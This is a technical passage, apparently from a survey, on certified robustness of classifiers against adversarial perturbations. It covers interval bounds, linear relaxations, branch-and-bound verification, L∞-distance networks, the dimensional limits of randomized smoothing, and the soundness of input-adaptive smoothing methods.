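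Smoothing's main advantage is that it gives developers more choice of network. They can apply it to transformers, the design behind most large language models and many image classifiers, without changing any layers. Lipschitz certification is harder to apply to transformers because their attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other. The rate at which the output changes therefore grows with the size of the values, much as the slope of x² grows with x. Replacement layers with known bounds on this rate exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design that scans a picture with small filters.

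Size is a smaller obstacle than it was in 2019, when Cohen and colleagues reported that only smoothing had produced certificates on ImageNet. LipNeXt, a Lipschitz design from 2026, reaches billions of parameters. It keeps its weight matrices orthogonal at every training update and replaces convolutions with a fixed shift of values between neighbouring positions, which preserves distances exactly. It also trains at reduced numerical precision to save computation, so the validity of its Lipschitz constant depends on rounding errors during training as well as in the final check.

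## How guarantees against L∞ changes are computed

Dividing an L2 radius by √d gives a valid L∞ guarantee, but leaves very little of the radius for a large image. Most certifiers designed for L∞ changes instead use the network's weights to compute, layer by layer, how much an attacker could change each value.

### Following a box through the network

Because an L∞ limit applies to each input value separately, the L∞ ball around x is a box, described exactly by the bounds xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε for each value. An L2 ball can't be described this way, because a larger change to one value leaves less room for changes to the others. Researchers also use the L∞ norm partly out of habit. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 39 verification methods, traces the norm's popularity to the fast gradient sign method, whose ε is an L∞ limit.

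Interval bound propagation computes a box for the values in every layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, store each box as a centre c and a half-width r. A linear (or affine) layer with matrix W and constant vector b turns them into

new centre = Wc + b

new half-width = |W|r,

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute values appear for the same reason as in the linear classifier, where the effects of the worst changes add up. ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so the certifier applies it to the lower and upper ends of each interval. After the last layer, the certifier issues a certificate if the predicted class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score. All this takes about as much computation as running the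 network twice.

The interval for each unit is as narrow as the previous box allows. But the new box can include combinations of values that never occur together, because the units all depend on the same input, and this error can build up with depth. For example, if a layer rotates a square of possible values by 45 degrees, the square no longer lines up with the axes, and the smallest box around it is √2 times as wide. Ten such layers turn the square by 450 degrees, which puts it back in place, but the intervals are now 32 times as wide. Orthogonal layers can therefore be among the worst for interval bounds, although they are ideal for L2 certificates.

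Gowal and colleagues avoid some of this error by merging the last layer with the comparison of scores. Suppose a hidden unit h lies between 1 and 3, and the two scores are 2h and h. Bounding each score separately shows only that the first is at least 2 and the second is at most 3, which doesn't prove that the first is higher. Subtracting the second score from the first before computing bounds gives h, which is at least 1, so the first score is always higher.

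### A network with two hidden units

An example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The margin is the second unit minus the first. On the clean input x = (0.6, 0.4), the units output 0.2 and 1.0, so the margin is 0.8.

With ε = 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The difference x₁ − x₂ has centre 0.2 and half-width 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so it runs from 0 to 0.4. The sum x₁ + x₂ has centre 1.0 and the same half-width, so it runs from 0.8 to 1.2. ReLU changes neither interval because neither contains a negative number. The margin is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, which is positive, so the certifier issues a certificate.

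The true minimum is 0.6. The attacker has to lower both inputs to bring the sum down to 0.8, but has to raise x₁ and lower x₂ to bring the difference up to 0.4. No single pair of values does both, but the intervals do not capture this.

### Replacing the bend with straight lines

A certifier avoids the mistake if it represents each unit's output as a formula in x₁ and x₂ instead of a range. Both units have non-negative inputs throughout the box, so the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.6.

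Keeping formulas gets harder when an interval contains zero, because ReLU then bends inside it. At ε = 0.2, the difference x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.2 to 0.6. A linear relaxation encloses the bent curve between straight lines. Over this range, ReLU(t) is never above the line that joins its two end points, 0.75t + 0.15. Putting this line in place of the first unit gives

margin ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.15 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.15.

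The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.3, at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.2. Intervals give a lower bound of 0 at this budget, so they can no longer certify the input.

| Method | Margin proved at ε = 0.1 | Margin proved at ε = 0.2 | L∞ radius proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Exact minimum | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Better bounds take more computation. For a network with l layers of w units each, Li and colleagues estimate that interval bounds take around lw² operations and most linear relaxations around lw³. They also report that widely used linear relaxations still prove much less robustness than an exact method.

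If interval bounds prove a radius of 2ε at the clean input, they prove a radius of at least ε at every input an attacker can reach with a budget of ε. This is because the box of radius ε around the attacked input lies inside the box of radius 2ε around the clean one, and a smaller box never gives wider intervals. This property matters to a defender who sees only the received input. In the example, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can move x to (0.6, 0.3), where intervals still prove a radius of 0.15. Linear relaxations may lack this property when the certifier picks the lines by a rule of thumb, since a smaller box can lead it to pick a worse line.

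### Splitting into cases

A branch-and-bound verifier removes the remaining error by considering each side of a bend separately. For the two-unit network at ε = 0.2, one split is enough. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the margin is 2x₂, which is at least 0.4. Where x₁ < x₂, the first unit is 0 and the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.6. The exact minimum is 0.4, the smaller of the two.

For a larger network, the verifier first computes a bound using a linear relaxation. If the bound is positive, the proof is finished. Otherwise the verifier picks an uncertain unit, meaning one whose input may be positive or negative, splits the problem into those two cases, and bounds each one again. It drops every part with a positive bound and stops if it finds an adversarial example. Once it has split on every uncertain unit, the network is linear in each part and the answer is exact, so the method is complete.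 But 30 uncertain units can produce about a billion parts, and the smallest CIFAR-10 network of Gowal and colleagues has 8,300 hidden units.

Clever programming is unlikely to remove this growth in the worst case. Deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example in a given ball is NP-complete. Such an example is easy to check, since one run of the network is enough, but finding it can be as hard as solving any logic puzzle made of yes-or-no variables. To see why, give each variable one input value, with 0 for no and 1 for yes. The L∞ ball with centre (0.5, …, 0.5) and radius 0.5 then contains every combination of answers. The clause "a or b or not c" becomes

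1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)),

which is 1 if any of the three parts holds and 0 if none does. The expression a − ReLU(2a − 1) is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so the network can subtract a large multiple of it to penalise answers that are neither yes nor no.

With m clauses, the total reaches m only when the answers satisfy every clause. The network returns one label when the total is above m − ½ and another otherwise. At the centre of the ball the penalty keeps the total low, so an adversarial example exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A complete verifier that was always fast would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Li and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no fast certifier can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the true radius on every network.

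These results concern the hardest networks, and complete verifiers are useful on small ones. In an example from Gowal and colleagues, PGD ran 200 steps from each of ten random starts and found no change within ε = 0.1 that made a network misclassify an MNIST picture of an 8. An exhaustive search found one that made the network classify the picture as a 2.

### Training the network to suit the bound

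The bounds also depend on how the network computes its answer. Near x = (0.6, 0.4), a network whose margin is the single hidden unit ReLU(2x₂) computes the same function as the two-unit network. Its interval bound at ε = 0.1 is 0.6, which is exact because x₂ enters the calculation only once. Certified training moves the network towards weights of this kind, for which a bound that takes little compute is good enough.

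Gowal and colleagues do this by adding the bound to the training loss. For each training picture they compute a set of worst-case scores, made up of the lowest possible score for the true class and the highest possible score for every other class. The loss is

κ · (error on the clean scores) + (1 − κ) · (error on the worst-case scores).

Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training. The developer then slowly lowers κ to ½ and raises ε to its target. Training is unstable without this schedule.

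Earlier researchers had concluded that training needed tighter relaxations, which took more computation. Gowal and colleagues got better results with intervals, because training was fast enough for larger networks and the networks adapted to the loose bound. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they cut the share of test pictures without a correct certified label from 78.22% to 67.96%. They also certified 6.13% of ImageNet pictures, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, at 1/255, where always guessing the same class would score 0.1%. These were the best results of 2018. For the final check, they ran a complete verifier for up to ten minutes per picture, and counted a picture as not robust if neither that verifier nor a fallback relaxation proved it robust.

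Certified training lowers accuracy on clean images for two reasons. First, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 can change the difference between two neighbouring pixels by up to 16/255, so a robust classifier cannot rely on edges fainter than that. Second, if interval bounds cannot prove that a pattern survives every permitted attack, the training loss penalises the network for using it, even when no such attack can erase it. In *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, Xu and Singh (2024) call this over-regularisation and say that looser bounds make it worse.

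Only the second loss is avoidable, and the training method SABR reduces it by propagating smaller boxes. For each training image, SABR searches for an adversarial example within distance ε − τ, then computes interval bounds over a box of radius τ around that example. This box leaves out most of the ball, so a low training loss no longer proves anything about the whole ball. Certificates remain valid because a sound certifier checks the finished network over the full ball before issuing one.

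Xu and Singh recover accuracy by assuming a weaker attacker, who must choose one perturbation in advance and add it to every image. Their networks reach up to 10.3% higher clean accuracy than networks from standard certified training. The standard attacker can choose a new δ for each x, so a guarantee against the weaker attacker is not a certificate in the standard threat model.

### Networks that measure L∞ distances

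Lipschitz certification also has an L∞ version. An ordinary linear layer suits it badly. The most it can stretch an L∞ distance is its largest row sum of absolute weights, and keeping that sum at 1 over thousands of inputs leaves each weight tiny. In 2021, Bohang Zhang and colleagues proposed replacing the weighted sum with a distance. Each unit stores a vector w and a number b and returns

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b.

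By the triangle inequality, moving x by δ changes this distance by at most ‖δ‖∞. If every unit in a layer changes by at most ‖δ‖∞, so does the largest change in the layer, and the same argument applies to the next layer. The whole network therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in the L∞ norm, for any values of w and b, and the developer does not need to constrain the weights. The top score can fall by ε while a rival's rises by ε, so

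certified L∞ radius = margin / 2.

For example, suppose each class score is minus the L∞ distance to a stored point, which is (0.7, 0.4) for class A and (0.2, 0.3) for class B. The input (0.6, 0.4) is at distance 0.1 from the first point and 0.4 from the second, so the margin is 0.3 and the certified radius is half the margin, 0.15. This radius is exact because lowering x₁ by 0.15, to 0.45, makes the two distances equal. Computing a certificate takes one run of the network and doesn't require boxes or a factor of √d.

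Units that compute an L∞ distance are hard to train because the distance depends only on the largest coordinate difference, so each training step adjusts a unit using only one of its inputs. The developers address this by starting with a smoother norm, in which every coordinate counts, and gradually changing it into L∞ during training.

### Why smoothing weakens as images grow

Randomized smoothing can use any classifier, so an L∞ version that worked on large images would be very useful, but Gaussian noise does not provide one. With σ = 0.5 and a top label that gets 99% of the votes, the L2 radius is 1.16. Dividing by √d gives an L∞ radius of about 5.3/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76/255, less than one brightness level, on ImageNet. Reaching 8/255 on ImageNet with the same share of votes would require an L2 radius of 12.2 and a σ of about 5.2, five times the difference between black and white.

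Cohen and colleagues suggested in 2019 that other kinds of noise might give natural guarantees for other norms. In 2020, three groups showed that this approach is very limited under L∞.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider noise that is drawn independently for each pixel from one symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ. Their proof uses a base classifier that adds up all the pixel values and returns A while the sum stays below a threshold. The noise in different pixels mostly cancels, so it moves the sum by only about σ√d. An attacker who brightens every pixel by ε moves the sum by εd. A change of a few times σ/√d per pixel is therefore enough to push the sum past the threshold. Their exact statement is that, if p_A is at least one half, no certificate based on p_A and p_B can have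 an L∞ radius above

(σ / (2√(2d))) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, this limit is 16.3/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2.3/255 on ImageNet, about three times the radius guaranteed with Gaussian noise. For a family of distributions that includes Gaussian and Laplace noise, Kumar and colleagues prove a limit that stays closer to the Gaussian radius when the vote is nearly unanimous. At p_A = 0.999, their limit for this family is 3.4 times the Gaussian radius, while the general limit is 7.2 times that radius.

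Noise spread evenly over a box does much worse, although a box seems the natural choice for L∞. If every pixel's noise is uniform between −b and b, the radius is below 2b/d, even when all votes agree. With σ = 0.5, this limit is 0.14/255 on CIFAR-10. The radius is so small because a box in 3,072 dimensions hardly overlaps a copy of itself shifted slightly along the diagonal, so votes counted in one box give almost no information about votes in the other.

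Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption that pixels get independent noise. They require a single noise distribution that gives a guarantee for every base classifier whenever the top label leads by more than t in vote share. Such noise has to hide any permitted shift, since otherwise some base classifier could detect the shift and change its vote. The L∞ ball contains many changes of length ε√d at right angles to each other, and the noise has to be large in all these directions at once. Blum and colleagues prove that the average squared noise per pixel is at least

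(ε²d / 800) · (1 − t)/t²,

and that the noise variance has to grow in proportion to d in at least 99% of the pixels. They conclude that dividing a Gaussian L2 radius by √d is almost the best that smoothing can do.

Because of the 800 in its bound, the theorem is a serious constraint only for large images. For changes of up to 8/255 and a lead of t = 0.5, it requires typical noise of at least 0.61 per pixel on ImageNet, on a scale where white is 1. On CIFAR-10 it requires only 0.09, which many classifiers can tolerate.

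In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) object that a need for large noise is only indirect evidence of a limit on certified accuracy. They prove that for any noise, including noise the defender chooses separately for each input, a certifier that uses only the label probabilities cannot reach useful certified accuracy at L∞ radii beyond the order of 1/√d.

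| | Noise that the theorem covers | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Independent and identical in each pixel | The certified radius is at most a constant times σ/√d |
| Blum and colleagues | Any single distribution that works for every base classifier | Noise variance grows in proportion to d in 99% of pixels |
| Yang and colleagues | Any, even if it varies with the input | No useful certified accuracy beyond the order of 1/√d |

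### Using more than the votes

All three theorems depend on the fact that a smoothing certificate is computed only from vote shares. It must therefore hold for every base classifier with those shares, including one that simply adds up pixel values, however unlikely that is for a network trained on photographs. The theorems do not prove that smoothed classifiers are fragile under L∞ attacks, and they do not apply to interval bounds or L∞-distance networks, whose certificates are computed from the weights. Higher dimension can still widen interval bounds, since the half-width |W|r adds up over all inputs, but training can keep that sum small.

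Ettedgui and colleagues conclude that the limits come from current certification methods rather than from smoothing itself. They propose measuring the votes under several kinds of noise, which supplies some of the missing information. Prior knowledge about the shape of the decision boundary can drastically reduce the number of noise distributions required. Because their analysis concerns L2 attacks, it gives a reason to doubt that the L∞ barrier cannot be overcome, but it does not provide a practical L∞ certificate.

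A certifier could also use the rate at which the vote share changes with each pixel, which would let it rule out the classifier that adds up all pixels. Ettedgui and colleagues cite work that obtains larger radii this way, but they add that even first derivatives take an extremely large amount of computation.

A developer can also build the missing information into the classifier. Suppose the classifier averages each 4 by 4 block of an ImageNet picture and all the smoothing is done on the resulting 56 by 56 picture. A change of at most ε in every pixel moves each average by at most ε, so the relevant dimension falls from 150,528 to 9,408. An L2 radius of 1.16 in the smaller picture then guarantees an L∞ radius of about 3.05/255 in the original, four times as large as without averaging. The guarantee improves because the calculation takes into account that the classifier ignores detail within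 each block, but the classifier can no longer use that detail. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) similarly smooths in a low-dimensional space that leaves out features of little statistical importance, which attackers could otherwise exploit. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also smooths in lower dimensions, to obtain L2 certificates for large inputs.

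### An L∞ budget with an L2 certificate

Dividing by √d shrinks the certified radius much less when an input has few values. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) applies smoothing to language models that label network connections as normal traffic or as a type of attack. A program writes 25 to 83 measurements of each connection, such as packet counts and port numbers, into a text prompt. Depending on the dataset, the sender directly controls 14, 25 or 27 of these measurements, and Li adds noise only to those.

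The attacker's budget is an L∞ change of 0.05 in each controlled measurement, after rescaling, but the certificates are in L2. An L2 radius of 0.05 has the same number as the budget and covers much less, since it guarantees an L∞ radius of only 0.010 to 0.013. To cover the whole budget, the L2 radius has to be at least 0.05 times the square root of the number of controlled measurements. Li reports certified accuracy at both radii, with σ = 0.25:

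| Dataset | Controlled measurements | L2 radius needed | LLaMA3-8B, at radius 0.05 | LLaMA3-8B, at the radius needed | Qwen3-8B, at radius 0.05 | Qwen3-8B, at the radius needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 | 0.187 | 76.2% | 69.4% | 67.5% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 | 0.250 | 81.7% | 65.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 | 0.260 | 75.6% | 65.5% | 69.0% | 64.9% |

Conversion lowers the scores by up to 16.7 percentage points, though one model's score does not change. The training recipe made a larger difference. The RT-IoT2022 figures come from models trained on four noisy copies of each example. With the usual two copies, certified accuracy at the radius needed was 3.0% and 3.6%. Each test set has only 120 to 168 connections, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

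Larger budgets are harder to certify. Running a language model is slow, so Li used only 200 noisy copies per connection. With that many copies, even a unanimous vote at σ = 0.25 proves a radius of at most about 0.46. The next budget in Li's threat model, 0.15 per measurement, needs an L2 radius of at least 0.56 on every dataset, so no connection could be certified for it at that noise level. Raising σ to 1.0 increased the median certified radius for LLaMA3-8B on CIC-IDS-2018 to 0.96 but lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.05 from 76% to 67%.

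## Defences that adjust themselves to each input

A developer who uses randomized smoothing normally picks one noise level σ for all inputs, but no single level suits them all. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for a CIFAR-10 classifier that removes noise with a diffusion model. At σ = 0.25, its ordinary accuracy is 86.6% and its certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5 is 57.0%, but it certifies no images at a radius of 1. At σ = 1.0, it certifies 19.3% of images at a radius of 1 and 4.9% at a radius of 2, but its ordinary accuracy drops to 48.0%.

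Strong noise also harms some classes more than others. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) cite measurements by Mohapatra and colleagues in which raising σ from 0.12 to 1 cut accuracy on cats from 67% to 22%, while accuracy on ships was still 68%. If the inputs that a network labels "cat" form a small region surrounded by other labels, most noisy copies of a cat picture fall outside it and count as votes for other labels.

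Some defences therefore choose a separate noise level σ(x) for each input. In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) start from an ordinary value of σ and adjust it in small steps toward a larger certified radius. The search ended at σ = 0.368 for one image and 0.423 for another. Without retraining, this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 40.1% to 47.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.0% to 53.6% on ImageNet.

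### The certificate covers a different classifier

Those gains come with a gap in the proof. Suppose an evaluator certifies a clean picture x and the method chooses σ(x) = 0.5.

1. The certificate proves that votes taken with noise of 0.5 give the same label everywhere within the radius, including at x + δ.
2. The attacker submits x + δ.
3. The deployed system has never seen x, so it computes σ(x + δ), which might be 0.3.
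4. The system takes its votes with noise of 0.3, and nobody has proved anything about those votes.

Súkeník and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which the base classifier f returns "inside" for points within distance 1 of the origin and "outside" for all others. At the point (50, 0), the certified radius keeps growing as σ grows, so the search raises σ until the developer stops it. If it stops at σ = 20, the label is "outside" and the certified radius is about 77.

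The certified ball contains the origin, which is 50 away. But at the origin, a search that starts at σ = 0.25 lowers σ, because less noise gives a larger radius there. "Inside" already gets 99.97% of the votes at σ = 0.25, so the system returns "inside" at the origin, where the certificate guaranteed "outside".

Cohen and colleagues' theorem is still correct. With σ = 20 at the origin, almost every noisy copy would land outside the small disc and the label would be "outside", but the deployed system never uses σ = 20 there. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge in the published version of their paper that the standard certificate doesn't apply directly to their classifier.

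### How far the noise level may vary

A proof could still work if σ(x + δ) were close enough to σ(x), and Súkeník and colleagues worked out how close the two values must be.

The standard proof looks for the base classifier that is most favourable to the attacker, and finds one with a flat boundary. It compares how likely each noisy copy z is under noise centred at x and under noise centred at x + δ. With noise levels σ₀ at x and σ₁ at x + δ, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is a constant plus

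‖z − x‖₂² / (2σ₀²) − ‖z − x − δ‖₂² / (2σ₁²).

Points with equal ratios lie on a plane if σ₀ = σ₁, because the terms in ‖z‖₂² cancel, and on a sphere otherwise. When the attacked input gets less noise than the clean one, the worst-case base classifier returns the rival label inside a ball and the original label outside it. When the attacked input gets more noise, the worst-case classifier returns the rival label everywhere outside a ball.

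Spherical decision boundaries are a serious problem in high dimensions because the length of the noise is predictable. Noise with d values has a length close to σ√d, and the length typically varies by only about 0.7σ, however large d is. For a CIFAR-10 picture with σ = 0.5, the length is about 27.7, give or take 0.35. If a base classifier returns B for any noisy copy within 26.6 of x and A for any copy farther away, A gets 99.9% of the votes at σ = 0.5. If σ falls to 0.476, the typical length falls to 26.4, and most copies get label B.

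No attack took place in this example, since both votes concern the same picture x. A change of less than 5% in the noise level was enough to reverse a nearly unanimous vote. Súkeník and colleagues compute how small σ₁/σ₀ may be before certification becomes impossible even for two identical inputs:

| Probability of the top label at x | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 256 by 256 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
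| 0.9 | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| 0.99 | 0.924 | 0.961 | 0.995 |
| 0.999 | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.994 |
| 0.99993 | 0.892 | 0.945 | 0.993 |

The last row gives the highest probability that a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies can establish. For a CIFAR-10 picture with a top label probability of 0.999, the noise at every input within the certified radius must be at least 0.953 times the noise at the centre. On ImageNet, the minimum is 0.994 times.

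Staying above these values isn't sufficient, because they apply at distance zero. If the attacker also changes the picture, σ can change by less, so the true limits are closer to 1. Estimating the runner-up's probability separately doesn't help, because the same limits then apply to that estimate. The limits depend on the certificate using only vote shares and noise levels, which means it must also cover base classifiers that no sensible training would produce. A real network might tolerate larger changes in σ, but these certificates cannot prove it.

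### Storing earlier answers

Alfarra and colleagues repair their method by adding a memory that prevents stored certificates from contradicting each other. The system stores every input it has classified, along with its label and certified ball. If a new input falls inside a stored ball, the system gives it the stored label. If the input lies outside but its ball would overlap a stored ball with a different label, the system shrinks the new ball until the two no longer overlap.

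In their experiments, the researchers never found two overlapping balls with different labels, so the memory never changed a result. Test pictures are far apart, so this is less reassuring than the researchers suggest. Súkeník and colleagues estimate that one could give all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures a radius of 4 or 5 without causing an overlap. A system that assigned such radii without any computation would pass the same check and beat every published method.

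The memory also does little in the standard threat model. The attacker submits x + δ but never x, so the system has no stored ball around x and computes σ(x + δ) instead. In the disc example, an attacker who moves (50, 0) to the origin gets the answer "inside", because nobody submitted (50, 0) first. An evaluator who certifies (50, 0) first will see "outside" at the origin and report a guarantee that users do not have.

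A certificate for the received input is no more useful. After answering, the system reserves a ball around x + δ for that label, so x would get the same label if it arrived later. This makes the certificate true, but the user still can't learn from it what label x would have received without an attack, which was the purpose of certifying.

An attacker can also exploit the memory, because answers depend on the order of the queries. An attacker who submits (50, 0) first reserves a ball of radius 77 and forces the wrong label on everyone who later submits the origin. Súkeník and colleagues add that two phones running the same classifier could give different answers within a certified radius unless they shared their memories. They raise similar objections to a 2021 method by Wang and colleagues, which divides the input space into regions as queries arrive and fixes σ within each region. For example,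 a face recognition camera at the door of a secure building could never restart without losing the regions that its earlier guarantees depend on.

### Noise that changes slowly

Súkeník and colleagues propose a fix that needs no memory. They require the logarithm of σ to change by at most r per unit of distance. At distance a from an input with noise level σ₀, the level then lies between σ₀e^(−ra) and σ₀e^(ra). They prove that only these two extremes need to be checked, so the certifier increases the radius step by step and stops when either extreme would allow the label to change.

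Their noise level depends on how far an input is, on average, from its 20 nearest training pictures:

σ(x) = σ_b · exp(r · (average distance − m)),

where σ_b is a base level and m a constant. The idea is that isolated pictures tend to lie far from a decision boundary and can take more noise. By the triangle inequality, moving a picture by some distance changes the average by at most that distance, so the limit on the rate of change holds automatically. A deployed system can compute σ from whatever it receives, and the proof already allows for a different level at the clean input.

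The guarantee is sound, but the noise hardly varies. With r = 0.01, a picture that is ten units farther from its neighbours than another gets 10.5% more noise. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the method certified more pictures than constant noise did at base noise levels of 0.12 and 0.25, mainly at large radii, and generally fewer at 0.5. Ordinary accuracy and the differences between classes did not change significantly. The computation was too numerically unstable to use on ImageNet.

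The researchers also built an artificial dataset to suit their formula. In two dimensions, adaptive noise raised accuracy from the 94.3% achieved with constant noise to 96.0%, but in 400 dimensions both methods scored 62.3%. They estimate that the permitted relative difference in noise between two randomly chosen pictures shrinks as 1/√d. They conclude that adaptive smoothing has limited potential to improve on constant noise.

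### Noise proved constant near the input

Sun and colleagues let σ differ widely between distant pictures, but prove that it stays the same near each one. Their method is unrelated to the 2024 method of the same name that smooths in lower dimensions. It uses two smoothed classifiers. The first, an estimator, picks a noise level for the input from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The second uses that level to label the picture. The estimator's own noise level is fixed, so the standard theorem gives a radius R_σ within which its choice cannot change. The second classifier's certificate gives a radius R_c for the label at the chosen level.

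Within the smaller of the two radii, every input gets the same σ, and with that σ every input gets the same label. The certified radius is therefore

min(R_σ, R_c).

If the estimator's certificate has radius 0.8 and the label's has radius 1.1, the final radius is 0.8. Each certificate comes from sampling, so it may be wrong. If the label's certificate fails with probability at most α and the estimator's with probability at most β, the result fails with probability at most α + β, whether or not the two errors are related. The experiments use 0.0005 for both, which gives the usual total of 0.1%.

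Sun and colleagues say that their proof, which uses Lipschitz continuity, avoids the limits found by Súkeník and colleagues. A simpler explanation is that the method never reaches those limits. The ratio σ₁/σ₀ is exactly 1 inside the certified ball, so Cohen and colleagues' original theorem applies unchanged, and the method guarantees nothing outside the ball.

This repair works for a defender who sees only the received input. If the certified radius at that input is at least ε, the ball contains the clean input, so the estimator would have chosen the same σ for the clean input and the classifier the same label. As in standard smoothing, an attack of size ‖δ‖₂ within the ball lowers each exact radius by at most ‖δ‖₂, so the defender can also predict when certificates will survive an attack.

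The ImageNet results, which use 10,000 noisy copies per certificate, show the downside of this flexibility. Multiscale, an earlier adaptive method by Jeong and Shin, tries several noise levels in turn and keeps the largest that yields a certificate.

| Certified accuracy at L2 radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant noise, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
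| Constant noise, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Dual Randomized Smoothing beats Multiscale at the three middle radii and loses to it at the smallest and largest. At every radius in the table, one of the two constant noise levels beats Dual Randomized Smoothing, even though only the latter's classifier was fine-tuned. Constant noise is therefore the better choice for a developer who knows the attacker's budget. The adaptive method suits a developer who wants reasonable certificates at both small and large radii from the same system, which neither constant level provides.

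On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned method did better at large radii, reaching 6.7% at a radius of 2, compared with 4.9% for constant noise of 1.0. At a radius of 0.5, it reached 45.3%, above the 39.2% for Multiscale but below the 49.5% for constant noise of 0.5. Certifying an image took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 seconds for standard smoothing.

### Counting every look at the input

In 2024, Lyu and colleagues let the system adapt to the attacked input, but counted that step as something the attacker can influence. Sun and colleagues describe this as a two-stage defence against L∞ attacks that divides a fixed noise budget between the stages.

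The arithmetic is simple for two looks at the same picture. Suppose the system first looks at the input through noise of level σ₁, decides from that noisy view how to process the picture, and then looks again through fresh noise of level σ₂. An attack δ shifts both views. Measured in units of the noise, the shifts are ‖δ‖₂/σ₁ and ‖δ‖₂/σ₂, and together they have length

‖δ‖₂ · √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

Two observations with noise of 0.71 therefore give as much information about δ as one observation with noise of 0.5, and they give the same radius for the same vote. The system never needs x without noise, so the attacker can affect the decision only through noisy observations that the proof already accounts for. This is why the second step can depend on the first in any way.

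The extra noise is worthwhile only if the first look reduces the noise needed in the second. Under L∞, hiding irrelevant pixels can achieve this. The L2 length of the worst L∞ attack grows with the square root of the number of values, so keeping only a quarter of them halves the largest possible shift in the second view, and half the noise then gives the same protection. An L2 attacker can put the whole change into the values that remain visible, so hiding the others does not reduce the noise needed in the worst case. This explains why Sun and colleagues object that the method does not carry over to L2. They also object that a fixed noise budget limits how well the method can adapt to each input.

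### UCAN and noise chosen from the clean picture

Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, report much larger gains than any of these repairs. Their method, UCAN, gives each pixel value i its own noise level σᵢ and also adds a fixed offset μ to the whole picture. If the top label's share of the votes would give a radius R under standard smoothing with noise of level 1, they prove that the label is constant for every δ with

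‖(δ₁/σ₁, …, δ_d/σ_d)‖ ≤ R.

In the proof, dividing each value by its own noise level σᵢ makes the noise equally strong in all directions, which reduces the problem to the standard one. The certified region is stretched along the values that get more noise, and the largest ordinary ball inside it has radius R times the smallest σᵢ. The offset doesn't appear in the formula because it moves the clean and attacked inputs equally.

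This result is sound for fixed noise levels and a fixed offset. UCAN has three ways of choosing them. The pattern-wise variant uses a preset pattern with less noise at the centre of the picture. The dataset-wise variant learns one set of values for a whole dataset. The certification-wise variant uses a small network, the generator, to compute σ(x) and μ(x) from each picture.

The headline gains come from the certification-wise variant. At an L2 radius of 2.25, Hong and colleagues report certified accuracy of 65% on CIFAR-10, where the best earlier method in their comparison had 23%, and 97% on MNIST, where the best had 40%. They give these as relative improvements of 182.6% and 142.5%. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 3.5 doubled from 19% to 38%. The paper's larger ImageNet figure, 121.1%, refers to the volume of the certified region instead of its radius. At ImageNet radii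 up to 1.5, UCAN's radius-based scores were lower than the best earlier ones.

Hong and colleagues devote a section to the problem with input-dependent noise. They reply that their σ(x) and μ(x) depend only on the clean input and stay the same for every perturbed version of it, so a single classifier applies throughout the ball. They describe the guarantee as conceptual, "rather than actually injecting noise into the perturbed inputs". They also argue that smoothing always depends on the clean input, since the certifier computes the radius from votes around x.

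The theorem does hold for the classifier they define, but its answer at x + δ is the majority vote over

x + δ + μ(x) + noise with levels σ(x).

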